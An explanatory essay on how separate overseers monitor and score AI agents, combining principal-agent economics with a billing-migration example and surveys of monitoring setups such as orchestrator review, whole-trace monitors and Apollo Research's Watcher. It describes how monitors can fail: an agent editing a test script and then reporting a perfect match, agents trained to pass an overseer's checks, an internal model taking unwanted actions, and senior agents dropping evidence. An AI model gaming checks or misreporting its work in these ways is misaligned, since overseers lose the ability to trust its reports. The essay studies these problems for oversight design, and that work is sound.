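# How separate overseers monitor and score individual AI agents

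## How does an overseer differ from the principal who sets an AI agent's objective?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions over several steps on someone's behalf. It may search files, run programs, edit code or place orders, and it chooses each step based on the result of the last one. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) contrasts agents with language models used as tools, where a person chooses the model, gives it one narrow job and stays in control throughout. People who use an agent give up part of that control to avoid doing the work themselves.

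The terms "principal" and "agent" come from economics and law. The principal is the person, organisation or agent that sets the objective and bears the result. In 1973, the economist Ross defined agency as a relation between two parties in which one acts for the other in some domain of decisions, and he found elements of it in nearly every contract. An overseer is a third party, either a person or a system, that observes the agent's actions and scores or reports on them but does not set its objective.

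Suppose a company wants to move its billing code to a new system and gives the work to three AI agents. A planner reads the old code and writes down what has to move and in what order. A coder rewrites it. A tester runs the old and new systems side by side and compares the invoices. A separate overseer then reads each agent's trace, the step-by-step record of its inputs, outputs, tool calls and (where the system keeps it) written reasoning, and scores each agent. The tester also looks for faults, but it is not an overseer, because it checks the code rather than the agents. It works on the company's instructions, and the overseer scores it too because the company wants to know whether it tested the code properly.

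### Four powers

Discussions of oversight often conflate four powers that different parties can hold: setting the objective, observing, scoring, and acting on the score. In the billing case, the company sets the objective, roughly that every customer should get the same invoice as before. The overseer observes by reading traces and scores by comparing them with a rubric, the written criteria for a score. The company keeps the power to act on the score by stopping an agent mid-run, retraining it or replacing it, though it could give the overseer some of that power. An overseer that can halt the coder is still an overseer, but it becomes a principal if it decides what the migration is for.

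The two roles are harder to separate in practice because objectives are incomplete. Suppose a company asks an AI coder to replace a billing system that has overcharged one customer for years, but never specifies whether the new system should reproduce the error. If the overseer marks the coder down for copying the overcharge, the overseer has filled in part of the objective. Scoring stays separate from setting the objective only to the extent that the principal writes the rubric, or at least reads it and agrees.

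Economists have divided the work of control in different ways. Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, break decisions into four steps: initiation (proposing), ratification (choosing among the proposals), implementation, and monitoring, which includes both measuring performance (scoring) and handing out rewards (acting on the score). Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, use "monitoring" more broadly, to include budget limits, pay policies and operating rules. Arrow (1984), in *The Economics of Agency*, uses it much more narrowly, for any information the principal has beyond the outcome itself. The word can therefore mean anything from reading a log to setting a salary, and some apparent disagreements about whether monitoring works are disagreements about which meaning is intended. Engineers also have reason to separate these functions. A preprint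 textbook by Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, lists authority, enforcement, evaluation and observability as distinct functions of a system for governing agents, in what it calls a working vocabulary.

### What the principal cannot see

Arrow gives two reasons why a principal would need more than the result. One is hidden action. The agent chooses an action *a*, and the principal sees only an outcome *x*, a random variable whose distribution depends on *a*. Because chance also affects *x*, the principal can't be sure which action produced it. If two per cent of invoices come out wrong after the migration, the coder may have been careless, or the payment provider may have changed its file format that week. Economists often call this problem moral hazard, a term from insurance that Arrow thought fitted only special cases.

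The other reason is hidden information. The agent bases its action on something it has observed and the principal has not, so the principal may see the action and still be unable to judge it. For example, anyone can see in the trace that the planner leaves customers on annual contracts until last. Whether that was wise depends on what the planner found in the old code, which nobody at the company has read for years.

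Much of what an employee does in a day leaves no record, but software can log every tool call an AI agent makes, so a good part of the hidden-action problem becomes a question of who reads the log and what resources that takes. Some of the problem remains, because a log of calls and text omits the computation inside the model. Hidden information is harder to address. The common law requires a human agent to pass on material facts that they know or should know, but Kolt points out that nobody can yet say reliably what an AI agent "knows", let alone whether it reports that accurately.

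### The three parts of agency cost

All this costs the principal something even when nothing goes badly wrong. Jensen and Meckling define agency cost as a sum:

agency cost = monitoring expenditure + bonding expenditure + residual loss

Monitoring expenditure is what the principal spends to control the agent's behavior. For the billing company, this includes the overseer's computing bill and the hours spent reading its reports. Bonding expenditure is what the agent spends to guarantee that it will not do certain harmful things, or that the principal will be compensated if it does. Residual loss is the money value of the difference that remains, after sensible monitoring and bonding, between the agent's decisions and those that would have been best for the principal. Examples include the loss from wrong invoices that still went out, or from a plan that took three weeks when two would have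 been enough.

Bonding is hard to apply to AI agents because they ordinarily own nothing and cannot put up a deposit, so compensation has to come from the firm that sells the agent. The coder can make each change reversible, but the company pays for that computing time too. The principal therefore bears much of the expense that a human agent would bear.

Kolt raises a more basic objection to borrowing the theory. Jensen and Meckling assume two parties who each pursue their own advantage, but with AI agents the problem is often competence rather than motivation. This matters for choosing remedies, since a bonus does not help an agent that cannot do the task (and whether rewards influence AI agents at all is a separate question). It matters less for measuring residual loss, which comes from the gap between the agent's decisions and those that would best serve the principal, whatever the cause.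 A coder that misreads a tax table creates that gap just as one that cuts corners does.

### Unclear cases

Many arrangements that people describe as oversight hold an odd selection of the four powers.

| Arrangement | Sets the objective | Observes | Scores | Acts on the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator that assigns and reviews | Yes, for each part | Yes | Yes | Yes, by reassigning work |
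| Judge model as training reward | In effect, partly | Yes | Yes | The training procedure does |
| Filter that blocks actions | No | One action at a time | Allow or refuse | Yes, at once |
| Benchmark | Only for its test tasks | During the test | Yes | No |
| User who approves steps | Usually | What the agent puts forward | Rarely | Yes, by refusing |

An orchestrator is an agent that splits a task, assigns the parts to other agents and combines their results. If the planner in the billing case both hands out the work and reviews it, it is a principal to the coder and the tester, and its review carries over its own mistakes. If its plan omits the rule that some Swiss invoices round to five centimes, code that follows the plan will still pass. Fama and Jensen expect that where decision-makers do not bear much of the financial consequence, surviving organisations will prevent any one person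 from having exclusive control over both making and checking the same decision. They allow an exception for small organisations in which one or two people have the relevant knowledge and stand to lose their own money. An orchestrator may have the knowledge, but it has no money to lose, so the exception does not cover it.

A judge model is a language model that acts as an overseer by scoring an agent's trace or result. When a developer uses those scores as a training reward, training pushes the agent towards whatever the judge rates highly, including what it rates highly by mistake. Kolt quotes the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who identified a principal–agent problem in the gap between the reward a designer specifies and the objective the designer has in mind. Even if the developer wrote the rubric, the judge's scores now partly serve as the agent's objective. If the same model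 read the same traces after training and its scores went only to the developer, it would be only an overseer.

A filter that refuses any command to delete rows from the live billing database has the power to act and uses it immediately, but it checks each command separately and doesn't assess the coder's work as a whole. Jensen and Meckling would count it as monitoring because it is an operating rule. Under the definition used here, it is a control, and it becomes an overseer only if it also reports which agent repeatedly triggers it.

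A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule. It helps the company choose a coder before it delegates anything. Kolt notes that it can be hard to tell beforehand whether a generic assistant will manage a specialised business task. But the people who run benchmarks are not monitoring this migration.

The user who approves each step is usually the principal, who has kept a veto. Fama and Jensen call this ratification, which means approving a proposal before anyone carries it out. If the steps are approved instead by an accounts clerk who had no part in setting the objective, the clerk is an overseer with a veto. Either way, the approvals reduce the benefit of delegating, and someone who has to confirm every step may feel they could just as well have done the job themselves.

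### Chains of delegation

Principal and agent are roles, and one party can hold both. In the version of the billing project where the planner hands out work, the company instructs the planner, the planner instructs the coder, and the coder may start a helper to convert date formats. The coder is then the planner's agent and the helper's principal. It bears the helper's result only in that a bad conversion becomes a fault in its own work, while the company bears the financial loss. The company's managers are in turn agents of its shareholders. Jensen and Meckling described the same pattern in ordinary firms, where a manager cannot perfectly control the divisional vice presidents he depends on, and concluded that agency costs arise at every level of an organisation.

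Under the common law, as Kolt describes it, an agent normally may appoint a subagent only if it reasonably believes that the principal consents, or if an emergency makes it impossible to ask. The agent remains responsible for what the subagent does. Kolt then asks whether an AI subagent should disclose information only to the agent that created it or also to the human at the top of the chain, who may know far less about what is happening. An overseer that reads only the planner agent's trace has a similar problem, because it sees the coder agent's work only through the planner's account.

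The overseer is also part of the chain of delegation. The company has delegated monitoring to the overseer and cannot fully observe how carefully it monitors, so hidden action and hidden information arise between the company and the overseer too.

### Kolt's doubts about monitoring

Kolt uses agency law to analyse AI agents, without claiming that they are agents in law. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a standard American summary of the common law published in 2006, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, at least "at present". Kolt identifies four problems: information asymmetry, authority, loyalty and delegation to subagents. Authority bears most directly on scoring. In his example, a user tells an agent to make $1 million on a retail web platform from a $100,000 investment, but does not specify the platform, products or customers. In the billing case, if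 the coder alters customer records to get the new code to run, an overseer cannot score that step without a view on what the company authorised. Loyalty is a problem because the for-profit firms that build the agents may have interests of their own, for instance in using a customer's confidential data to train new models.

Kolt then considers the usual remedies (incentives, monitoring and enforcement) and doubts that any of them applies unchanged to AI agents. A principal can rarely check everything a human agent does, because checking costs too much or takes the very skill for which she hired the agent. Monitoring AI agents is harder still. They act at a speed and scale that make watching expensive, they may take on business decisions for which no clear standard exists, and they sometimes do things nobody would have predicted. Drawing on the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski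 and Nicholson Price, he argues that human monitors are a poor solution because they would be checking systems meant to outperform people. He finds AI monitors promising but also dangerous. They share the weaknesses of the agents they watch, and if people come to trust the arrangement, its failures will do more damage. Even at its best, he writes, monitoring only identifies problems and "does not penalize or prevent them."

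Kolt's argument is conceptual, and he does not measure how well any monitor performs. His doubts concern different powers of an overseer (observing, scoring and acting on the score), so they differ in how much they prove. Speed and scale make agents more expensive to observe, but a cheap, fast AI reader could reduce that expense. That reader would not help score a business decision that has no agreed standard, even with a complete trace. The complaint that monitoring does not prevent anything concerns acting on the score, and it holds for monitoring in Arrow's sense but not in Jensen and Meckling's, which includes operating rules. Kolt grants in a footnote that monitoring may change how agents behave, citing research on human managers. He still wants more visibility into how companies build and run AI agents, together with rules on liability and a duty to interests beyond the user's.

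### One agent's score and the whole system's result

A company that must decide which agent to replace learns little from a single score for the whole migration, even if it mainly cares about the invoices, because the same result can come about in many ways. If the coder makes a serious mistake and the tester catches it, the invoices are right despite the coder's error. The invoices may also be wrong when all three agents worked well, for example if the payment provider changes its format overnight.

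Arrow describes a case, taken from the economist Bengt Holmström, in which a principal pays a team based only on its total output. Each member *i* takes an unobserved action *aᵢ* at a private cost. The principal works out the best achievable total output, *x\**, and promises each member a fixed share of it, large enough to cover the cost of doing that member's part. If output falls short of *x\**, nobody is paid. Everyone doing their part is then an equilibrium, meaning that no member gains by changing their action alone.

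That equilibrium is far from the only one. In an invented example, three members produce output equal to the sum of their actions, and each bears a cost of *aᵢ*²/20. The best plan is for each to produce 10 at a cost of 5, and each receives 10 if the total reaches 30. If one member drops to 8, the other two do better to produce 11, at a cost of 6.05 each, than to lose their 10. The total is still 30, so the principal sees no difference. All three doing nothing is also an equilibrium, since no member would find it worthwhile to produce 30 alone. Arrow calls the scheme "hardly satisfactory" and says it amounts to collective punishment. AI agents may have no private cost of effort, in which case the argument about shirking does not apply to them, but the principal still cannot tell 8, 11 and 11 from 10, 10 and 10 by looking at the total.

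Arrow mentions that when several agents face the same uncertainty, a principal can estimate what each one did by comparing it with the average. The company could do this by running three coders on the same module, at three times the price, but not with a planner, a coder and a tester, because their jobs are different.

A score for one agent therefore needs its own standard, which accounts for what that agent received from the others. In the earlier example, the plan omitted the Swiss rounding rule and the coder followed it exactly, so the invoices are wrong. The coder's work is sound if judged by the plan but a failure if judged by the invoices. Perhaps a good coder would have noticed the omission and asked, but if the company expects that, it has to put it in the rubric.

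## When does a principal gain by adding a separate overseer?

An overseer costs money, and the company moving its billing code can already see whether the invoices come out right. The overseer adds a second signal about each agent's work. Economists worked out in the 1970s when such a signal is worth having.

### The informativeness principle

Holmström (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, studied a principal who sees a result *x* but not the action *a* behind it. He asked when a further signal *y*, which both parties can see, would allow a better contract. Economists call his answer the informativeness principle: a further signal has value if, and only if, it carries information about the agent's action that the result does not already carry. In symbols, *y* is worthless exactly when the joint probability of result and signal splits into two factors:

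f(x, y; a) = g(x, y) · h(x; a)

The action *a* appears only in *h*, which does not contain *y*, so anyone estimating *a* can use *x* and ignore *y*. Statisticians then call *x* a sufficient statistic for the pair *x* and *y*. If the probability does not split this way, both parties can do better with a contract that uses *y*.

Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), illustrates a worthless signal with burglary insurance. A householder's precautions make a break-in less likely but don't affect how much the burglar takes. The break-in is evidence about the precautions, and the size of the loss adds nothing to that evidence. The insurer should therefore charge a fixed deductible and cover the rest of the loss.

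A signal can be valuable even if it isn't about the agent. In an example from the 1979 article, a repairman's effort determines how long a machine is likely to run, but the machine also contains a component he cannot control. If the owner can find out which part failed, the best contract pays the repairman more when the failure was in that component. In the billing case, an overseer who reports only that the payment provider changed its file format overnight has told the company something about the coder, because the change explains the bad invoices. Accountants have a rule that pay should depend only on what a person controls. Holmström reads it as a rule to use the most informative measure available, even if it includes things the person does not control.

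Holmström also proves that any informative signal, even a noisy one, has some value if it is free to obtain and use. Tying pay to an erratic overseer's verdict exposes a risk-averse agent to more risk, but the principal can let pay depend on the verdict very slightly. For small enough stakes, the extra risk is negligible compared with the gain in incentives. The proof does not establish how large the signal's value is, but it cannot exceed what the principal would gain by observing the action directly, which may itself be small.

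The model assumes an agent who dislikes both effort and risk, and two parties who agree on all the probabilities. It also uses a mathematical shortcut, the first-order approach, which checks only that the agent would not gain from small changes in effort, rather than comparing every possible action. *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* extends the principle to models that do not use this shortcut, and notes that a standard textbook by Bolton and Dewatripont counts the principle among the few general results in research on moral hazard.

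### What an overseer is worth in one example

Suppose that diligence costs the agent the equivalent of 1 unit of pay and raises the chance of success from 60% to 80%. The overseer passes 90% of diligent runs and 30% of careless ones. For a given level of effort, its verdict is independent of whether the run succeeds. The agent maximizes its expected pay minus the cost of effort, and the company cannot fine it. The company looks for the smallest bonus that makes diligence worthwhile for the agent.

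Effort makes the bonus more likely, and the extra expected pay has to cover the cost of 1. This gives:

bonus = cost of effort ÷ (chance of the bonus if diligent − chance if careless)

*Moral Hazard in LTI Dynamics* (Jeong, Su and colleagues, 2026) derives a more general version, with discounting and risk aversion, for an agent that chooses between two ways of controlling a physical system. The company can pay when it gets the result, when the overseer gives a pass, or only when it has both.

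| The company pays on | Chance if diligent | Chance if careless | Bonus | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 80% | 60% | 5.00 | 4.00 |
| The overseer's pass | 90% | 30% | 1.67 | 1.50 |
| Success and a pass | 72% | 18% | 1.85 | 1.33 |

The last bonus is slightly larger than the second, but the company pays it less often. Making the bonus depend on the overseer as well as the result cuts the expected cost from 4 to 1.33, so the overseer is worth at most 2.67 per run. A company that already had this overseer would save only 0.17 by making the bonus depend on success as well.

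The expected cost is *l*/(*l* − 1) times the cost of effort, where *l*, the likelihood ratio, is the chance of the paid-for event with diligent work divided by its chance with careless work. The ratio is 1.33 for success, 3 for a pass and 4 for the two together. Holmström shows that the best pay in his model also rises with the likelihood ratio, and that a better result does not always have a higher ratio. For example, a migration that shows no discrepancies on the first attempt may be evidence of carelessness if the usual cause is a tester that compared the new system with itself.

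The overseer may be worth less than 2.67, because without it the company might not pay for diligence at all. If a success is worth 10 to the company, diligence adds 2 to the expected value of a run. Without the overseer, diligence would cost 4, so the company would pay no bonus and accept careless work. With the overseer, diligence costs 1.33, so the overseer is worth only the 0.67 the company gains. The overseer is worth the full 2.67 only if a success is worth at least 20.

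In this example, an overseer adds nothing if the company can fine the agent. If the company pays 2 for a success and charges 3 for a failure, a diligent agent expects 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 3 = 1, which covers the cost of its effort, while a careless one expects 0. Diligence then costs the company 1 without an overseer, the least it could cost under any arrangement. The overseer's value in the example therefore comes entirely from the ban on fines. In the 1979 model, it comes from the agent's dislike of risk, which makes it expensive to tie the agent's pay closely to an uncertain result.

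### Joint production and the specialist monitor

In the example, one agent has its own result, but the planner, the coder and the tester share theirs. Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz (1972), in *Production, Information Costs, and Economic Organization*, argued that specialist monitors exist because of this kind of joint production. When two men lift heavy cargo into a truck together, nobody can tell from the loaded truck how much each of them lifted, so either can ease off and bear only part of the loss. Watching them work may be easier than inferring each man's contribution from the output, so it can be worthwhile for one person to specialise in watching.

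Alchian and Demsetz give the monitor the power to change who is on the team and, as a reason to watch well, whatever is left after the others are paid. Someone who observes, scores, acts on the score and also bears the result is closer to a principal than to a separate overseer. They explain why someone should specialise in monitoring, but not why that should be someone other than the owner.

A team might try to manage without a monitor by dividing its output among the members. Holmström (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, analysed the free riding that results. No rule that always shares out the whole output, and nothing more, can make the best plan an equilibrium. Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, gives the full proof. Under the best plan, the burden of each member's last bit of effort exactly equals the output it adds. To keep a member from dropping that effort, the rule must reduce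 their share by the whole fall in output. But nobody knows who eased off, so every member's share has to fall by that amount. With three members, the deductions must total three times the fall in output, but a team that shares out exactly what it produces can deduct only the fall itself.

The earlier three-member team shows the size of the loss. An action of *a* costs *a*²/20, and the best plan is for each member to produce 10. If each receives a third of the output, each stops at 3.33, where the cost of producing one more unit, *a*/10, reaches 1/3. Total output is then 10 instead of 30, and output minus the cost of effort falls from 15 to 8.33.

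Holmström's remedy has the principal run a payment scheme that need not pay out all the output, rather than watch the members. The all-or-nothing bonus that Arrow described is one such scheme, with the weaknesses he pointed out. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, shows that a scheme that holds money back does not generally secure the best effort when members dislike risk. A discussion paper, *Joint Production in Teams*, shows that sharing out all the output can also work if the output has enough dimensions. For three members who each make one choice, two dimensions are generally enough. A company that measured both the accuracy of the invoices and the time taken to produce them might then have less need to watch anyone.

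*Incentives, Team Production, Transaction Costs and the Optimal Contract* fits an agency model to payroll records from a copper mine that paid bonuses to whole teams, and compares profits under the bonus system with those possible under full information. In the model, incentive problems and free riding within teams account for two-thirds of the shortfall, and the simple form of the bonus accounts for the rest. The estimate depends on the model, since nobody observed the mine under full information, and it describes people with tiring jobs, not AI agents.

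### When an overseer does not pay

An overseer adds little when the result is easy to verify and careless work rarely achieves it. Suppose a script can compare every invoice from the old and new systems in a few minutes, and that diligent migrations pass it 95% of the time and careless ones 5%. A bonus for passing the script then has an expected cost of 1.06. Since no scheme can cost less than 1, even a perfect overseer would save only 0.06 per run. Holmström describes an extreme case in which a diligent agent can never fall below a certain result. Any worse result then proves that the agent slacked, and if the principal can punish severely enough, it needs no other signal. Both cases assume that the result covers everything the company wants. A script that compares only invoice totals does not check the tax lines.

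A signal that repeats the result is also worthless, even if it looks accurate. Suppose a judge model reads only the last line of the trace and passes 90% of successful runs and 30% of failed ones, regardless of how the coder worked. A run then both succeeds and passes 72% of the time when the coder is diligent and 54% of the time when it is careless. The bonus rises to 5.56, and the expected cost is 4, the same as without the judge. The useful overseer has the same pass rates, but for diligent and careless runs rather than successful and failed ones. A company that tests an overseer only on whether it agrees with the result cannot tell the two apart.

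Monitoring can also cost more than the faults it prevents. In the worked example, any fee above 2.67 per run is too high. If a success is worth only 5, diligence adds 1 to the expected value of a run but costs at least 1.33 to secure, so the company should turn down the overseer even if it is free. Jensen and Meckling's agency cost includes both the cost of monitoring and the loss from remaining faults, so a principal who wants to keep the total low will accept some faults.

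Oversight costs less when the overseer reads fewer runs. Holmström notes that a principal can save by paying for the extra signal only after a bad result, or only at random. In the worked example, the company saves by skipping failures instead, because it pays nothing for a failed run whatever the overseer's verdict. It can save more by having the overseer read only one successful run in ten and paying a bonus of 18.50 for a pass. The expected bonus stays at 1.33, and the overseer reads 8% of diligent runs instead of all of them. A risk-averse agent would want extra pay for accepting a less certain bonus. The agent also has to believe that the checks will happen, but once the work is done, the company can save both the overseer's fee and the bonus by skipping them.

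### Delegating the monitoring

That temptation is one reason to hand the checking to someone else. Strausz (1997), in *Delegation of Monitoring in a Principal-Agent Relationship*, compares a principal who monitors an agent's hidden action herself with one who has a supervisor do it. Both use the same monitoring technology, so any gain from delegation can't come from the supervisor being cheaper or more skilled. Strausz also assumes that the monitoring signal is private information and that nobody can commit to monitoring. He then proves that delegation is profitable because the principal can regulate incentives better (the incentive effect) and commit to a broader range of wage structures (the commitment effect).

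The billing example suggests how such effects could arise, though it is not Strausz's model. If the company reads the trace itself and nobody else sees what it finds, it saves 1.85 on a successful run by claiming that the coder failed the check. A coder that expects this has no reason to be diligent. An overseer who receives the same fee for either verdict gains nothing from a false report, so the company's promise becomes more believable. The overseer also gains nothing from reading carefully, but the company can reward an overseer for reading well and has no similar way to reward itself. If the overseer and the coder can collude, the commitment effect shrinks, but *Delegation of Monitoring in a Principal-Agent Relationship* finds that the incentive effect still makes delegation profitable.

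### Which assumptions are doubtful for AI agents

In all of these models, the agent or each team member finds their own effort a burden, and pay can offset it. An AI coder that runs on the company's own account may have no such burden, and it has no use for a bonus of 1.85. An AI planner, coder and tester also don't divide the revenue, as members do in the team models. But the measurement problem that Alchian and Demsetz described doesn't depend on motives.

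The incentive models fit the firm that sells the agent better than they fit the agent itself. A vendor that receives a fee per successful migration pays for the computing time, so it has a reason to use less on each run. But a vendor can also pay fines, and a large one can easily bear the risk of a single contract. An overseer would add little to a contract with penalties for such a vendor, by the arithmetic above, unless the contract capped the penalties.

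For the AI agent itself, the statistics carry over more easily than the incentives. Holmström finds it surprising that the best contract pays as if the principal were inferring the agent's effort, because in the model she already knows what effort her contract will produce. A company that has just installed a new coder does not know whether it works carefully. If the company starts at even odds that the coder's runs follow the diligent rates or the careless ones, one success raises the probability of a careful coder to 57%. A pass from the overseer on that run then raises it to 80%, while a fail lowers it to 16%.

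This use of the overseer requires more than the informativeness principle does. A company whose only decision is whether to keep or replace the coder gains from a signal only if some verdict would change that decision. If the company would replace the coder when the estimate falls below 40%, the overseer's verdict after a success can change the decision. A much noisier overseer, whose verdicts could move the estimate only between 52% and 62%, would be informative but wouldn't help with that decision. Its reports might become useful after many runs if its errors are independent from one run to the next.

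In the models, the overseer's accuracy is also fixed and known. But when the coder is software, a developer may train it on the overseer's verdicts, and its careless work may then pass more often. If careless runs passed 80% of the time instead of 30%, the expected cost of paying only when a run both succeeds and passes would rise from 1.33 to 3. The overseer's maximum value would drop from 2.67 to 1, even though it still passed the same share of diligent runs.

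When software does the monitoring, the company can choose whether some of Strausz's assumptions hold. It can store traces and verdicts where the vendor can inspect them, so the signal is no longer private, and it can let a program outside its control pick the runs to check. Both steps would reduce the advantage of delegation that he identified. His assumption of identical technologies is also doubtful. A manager may need a day to read a trace that a judge model reads in a minute, and that difference alone could justify delegating.

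## Which monitoring arrangements are used when several agents share the work?

A company that pays for an overseer must also decide where to put it. In the billing migration, the planner could check the coder's work as it comes back, a separate model could approve each command before it runs, or someone could read all three traces a week later. Five facts describe any such arrangement: who watches, what the watcher sees, when it looks, what it may do and whom it reports to.

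| Who watches | What it sees | When it looks | What it may do | To whom it reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator that assigned the work | Subagents' reports, and any files it opens | When each part comes back | Accept, redo or reassign | The principal, through its final answer |
| Dedicated reviewing agent | An agent's whole trace so far | During the run | Pause the run | The user |
| Peer agents | Each other's answers or drafts | Between rounds of work | Object or vote | Each other, or a senior agent |
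| Inline reviewer | One proposed action and part of the trace | Before the action | Allow, refuse or ask a person | The agent and its user, sometimes a security team |
| Norm monitor | The events that the system lets it observe | Before or after each event | Block, or declare a breach | Whoever runs the system |
| Judge model | The finished trace or result | Afterwards | Score or flag | Developers, human reviewers or an automatic procedure |
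| Outside investigator | The records and access that the company grants | Usually after an incident | Publish findings | The company, sometimes the public |
| Layered monitor at a laboratory | Internal activity, written reasoning and tool calls | During the run | Alert staff, who can stop the run | Safety, security and research teams |

The timing of a review limits what a monitor can do. A monitor that reviews an action before it happens can prevent harm, but it has only seconds to decide and can't take into account how the run ends. Reviewing afterwards gives it the whole trace, but it's too late to undo anything. Many companies will therefore want more than one arrangement.

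### Orchestrators that review their own subagents

An orchestrator has to read its subagents' reports to combine them, so having it review them as well adds little work. But it is hard to tell whether it has done so, because an orchestrator that weighed four reports and one that merely counted votes may reach the same conclusion in the same confident prose. In *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a test that distinguishes the two. They wrote the subordinates' material in advance, changed one property of it, kept the rest of the case fixed and observed what the senior agent did.

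The tasks come from a conference's peer review, the US Supreme Court and inquiries by UK parliamentary committees. The rules of these institutions require senior people to weigh arguments, verify assertions and relay evidence faithfully when handling material from people below them. Eight models played the senior roles in 12,392 episodes. In half the episodes, the prompt gave only the role and the task. In the other half, it also listed the role's duties.

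In the peer-review task, an area chair reads a paper, four reviews and the authors' reply, and recommends acceptance or rejection. A program chair then reads the same material and the recommendation, and makes the decision. In the critical version, three generic reviews argued against the conference's real decision, and one review that cited the paper's content argued for it. With the plain prompt, the program chair sided with the three generic reviews 48% of the time. The rate ranged from 20% for Claude Opus 5 to 71% for GLM-5.3.

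Some of those decisions would have gone the same way without any reviews. Agents that saw only the paper disagreed with the conference's decision 31% of the time, and that decision doesn't prove a paper's quality. The reviews therefore raised the rate of disagreement by about 17 percentage points on average, with no increase for Claude Opus 5 and 47 points for GLM-5.3. Removing the numerical scores barely changed the result, so the agents were responding to which side the review texts took. Larger majorities had more influence. In a smaller test with four models, chairs sided with two generic reviews against one in 28% of cases and with four against one in 62%.

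The court task went much better. A model acting as judge wrote a ruling from the record of a real case and both sides' arguments, one of which misstated a procedural fact, usually the lower court's decision. Only 2.9% of rulings repeated the error. The models may have checked the record or known the case from training, but the test doesn't show which. With the plain prompt, though, only 9% of rulings openly corrected the error. If a planner likewise uses the right figure without mentioning that the coder misreported it, the company can't count the mistake against the coder.

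In the parliamentary task, a committee chair wrote a report from witnesses' evidence. Xie and colleagues added two limitations, such as a sample size or a restricted period, to one main claim from each of two witnesses. With the plain prompt, reports that cited such a claim left out both limitations 47% of the time, ranging from 20% for Claude Opus 5 to 65% for GLM-5.3-Flash. The true rate is uncertain because three human annotators who labelled a sample of the reports arrived at rates between 14% and 85%, so the figures are more useful for comparing models than for estimating how often reports omit such limitations.

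In the median episode, the chair opened every file in the case, so simple carelessness doesn't explain these failures. General ability doesn't seem to explain them either. GLM-5.3 ranked third of the eight models on a general capability index but last on the average of the three duties, although eight models are too few to settle the question. Listing the duties in the prompt cut the rate of siding with generic majorities from 48% to 28%, and the loss of limitations from 47% to 33%. But it also made chairs more willing to overrule good advice. When the detailed reviews formed the majority and supported the conference's decision, chairs' agreement with them fell from 99% to 91%.

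An orchestrator that both manages and reviews subagents produces an answer and a judgement of each subagent, but the company usually sees only the answer. The study gives a reason to trust that answer more on facts the orchestrator can check against a record than on the quality of arguments or the strength of evidence. Suppose three subagents tell the orchestrator in general terms that old discount codes can be removed, and a fourth names two customers whose contracts still depend on them. The orchestrator's summary may follow the three, and it won't show that the fourth did the best work.

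Adding a program chair above the area chair made little difference. The program chair's decision matched the area chair's recommendation in 933 of 944 cases with the plain prompt, and in 891 of 939 when the prompt told the program chair to override recommendations based only on vote counts. Under the informativeness principle, a verdict that nearly always repeats an earlier one has almost no value.

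None of this proves that managing makes an agent a worse reviewer. The senior agents had not assigned the work they read and could not ask questions, and Xie and colleagues did not test the same models as reviewers outside a hierarchy. The billing company could ask the planner to write a verdict on each agent before writing its summary. It could also give the reports to a separate reviewer that doesn't see the planner's recommendation. Both changes seem sensible, but the study didn't test them.

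### Dedicated reviewers and peers

A dedicated reviewing agent monitors the work without taking part in it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes one. OpenAI had given some staff access to an internal model that could work unattended for very long periods, and paused that access after the model took unwanted actions. OpenAI's existing checks assessed one action at a time, so they could miss a series of acceptable steps that led to something the user would have refused. The new monitor reads the whole trace as the session proceeds. It can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether the work continues.

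For example, a coding agent might edit the testing agent's comparison script in the second hour and report a perfect match in the fifth. Neither step is strange alone, but a reviewer with the whole trace can connect them if the edit appears in that trace and not in a helper agent's.

OpenAI tested the monitor by replaying a few situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the misses low-severity. It published no rates, and a replayed model does not always repeat what it did before. The result supports reading whole traces but provides little evidence of how the monitor would do on failures OpenAI had not already seen. The first version also interrupted users too often, and OpenAI has been tuning it since.

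Peer review needs no additional agent, and a peer may know the work well. The company could have the coder read the tester's report and the tester read the coder's changes, or have each agent in a longer chain check the one before. But peers can influence one another's judgments. Xie and colleagues cite question-answering experiments by Qu and colleagues in which simulated peers misled an agent that was initially right far more easily than they corrected one that was wrong. They also cite a study by Hu and Qu of a panel that voted on whether items were safe. When all the panel's members saw the same misleading cue from their peers, the majority wrongly flagged every harmless item as unsafe.

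A majority vote reduces errors only if the voters don't all make the same ones. Suppose each of three reviewers wrongly approves 20% of bad work. If their errors are independent, a majority approves 10.4% of it. If they use the same model and always err together, the majority still approves 20%, so the two extra reviewers add expense without reducing errors. Having reviewers write their verdicts before seeing anyone else's stops them from influencing each other, but doesn't remove the errors they already share.

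### Inline reviewers and Apollo Research's Watcher

An inline reviewer approves or rejects each proposed action before it takes effect. Apollo Research's *From Research to Product* describes Anthropic's auto mode, which decides whether Claude Code, the company's coding agent, should take its next action. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a similar auto-review mode. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, another model examines tool calls that need elevated permissions and either blocks risky ones or asks the user to confirm them.

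Apollo Research, an AI safety company, sells an inline reviewer called Watcher that works with both agents. Apollo Research's *Apollo x Tailscale* (2026) introduced it in February 2026 with the argument that human attention becomes the bottleneck once an organisation runs hundreds of agents. Watcher puts a proposed action through up to three stages:

1. Fixed rules approve or refuse actions that match known patterns. By default they approve any action that only reads.
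2. A small, fast model (triage) looks at what the rules did not settle, and approves it or passes it on.
3. A larger model (the gateway) makes the final call. It sees more of the trace, the triage model's assessment and the user's recent decisions in the same session.

Apollo Research's *Announcing Watcher Live* reports that, of every 1,000 actions in the company's own traffic, the rules settle about 550, about 60 reach the gateway, and Watcher blocks fewer than one. When Watcher blocks an action, it either tells the agent why, so that the agent can try something else, or asks the developer.

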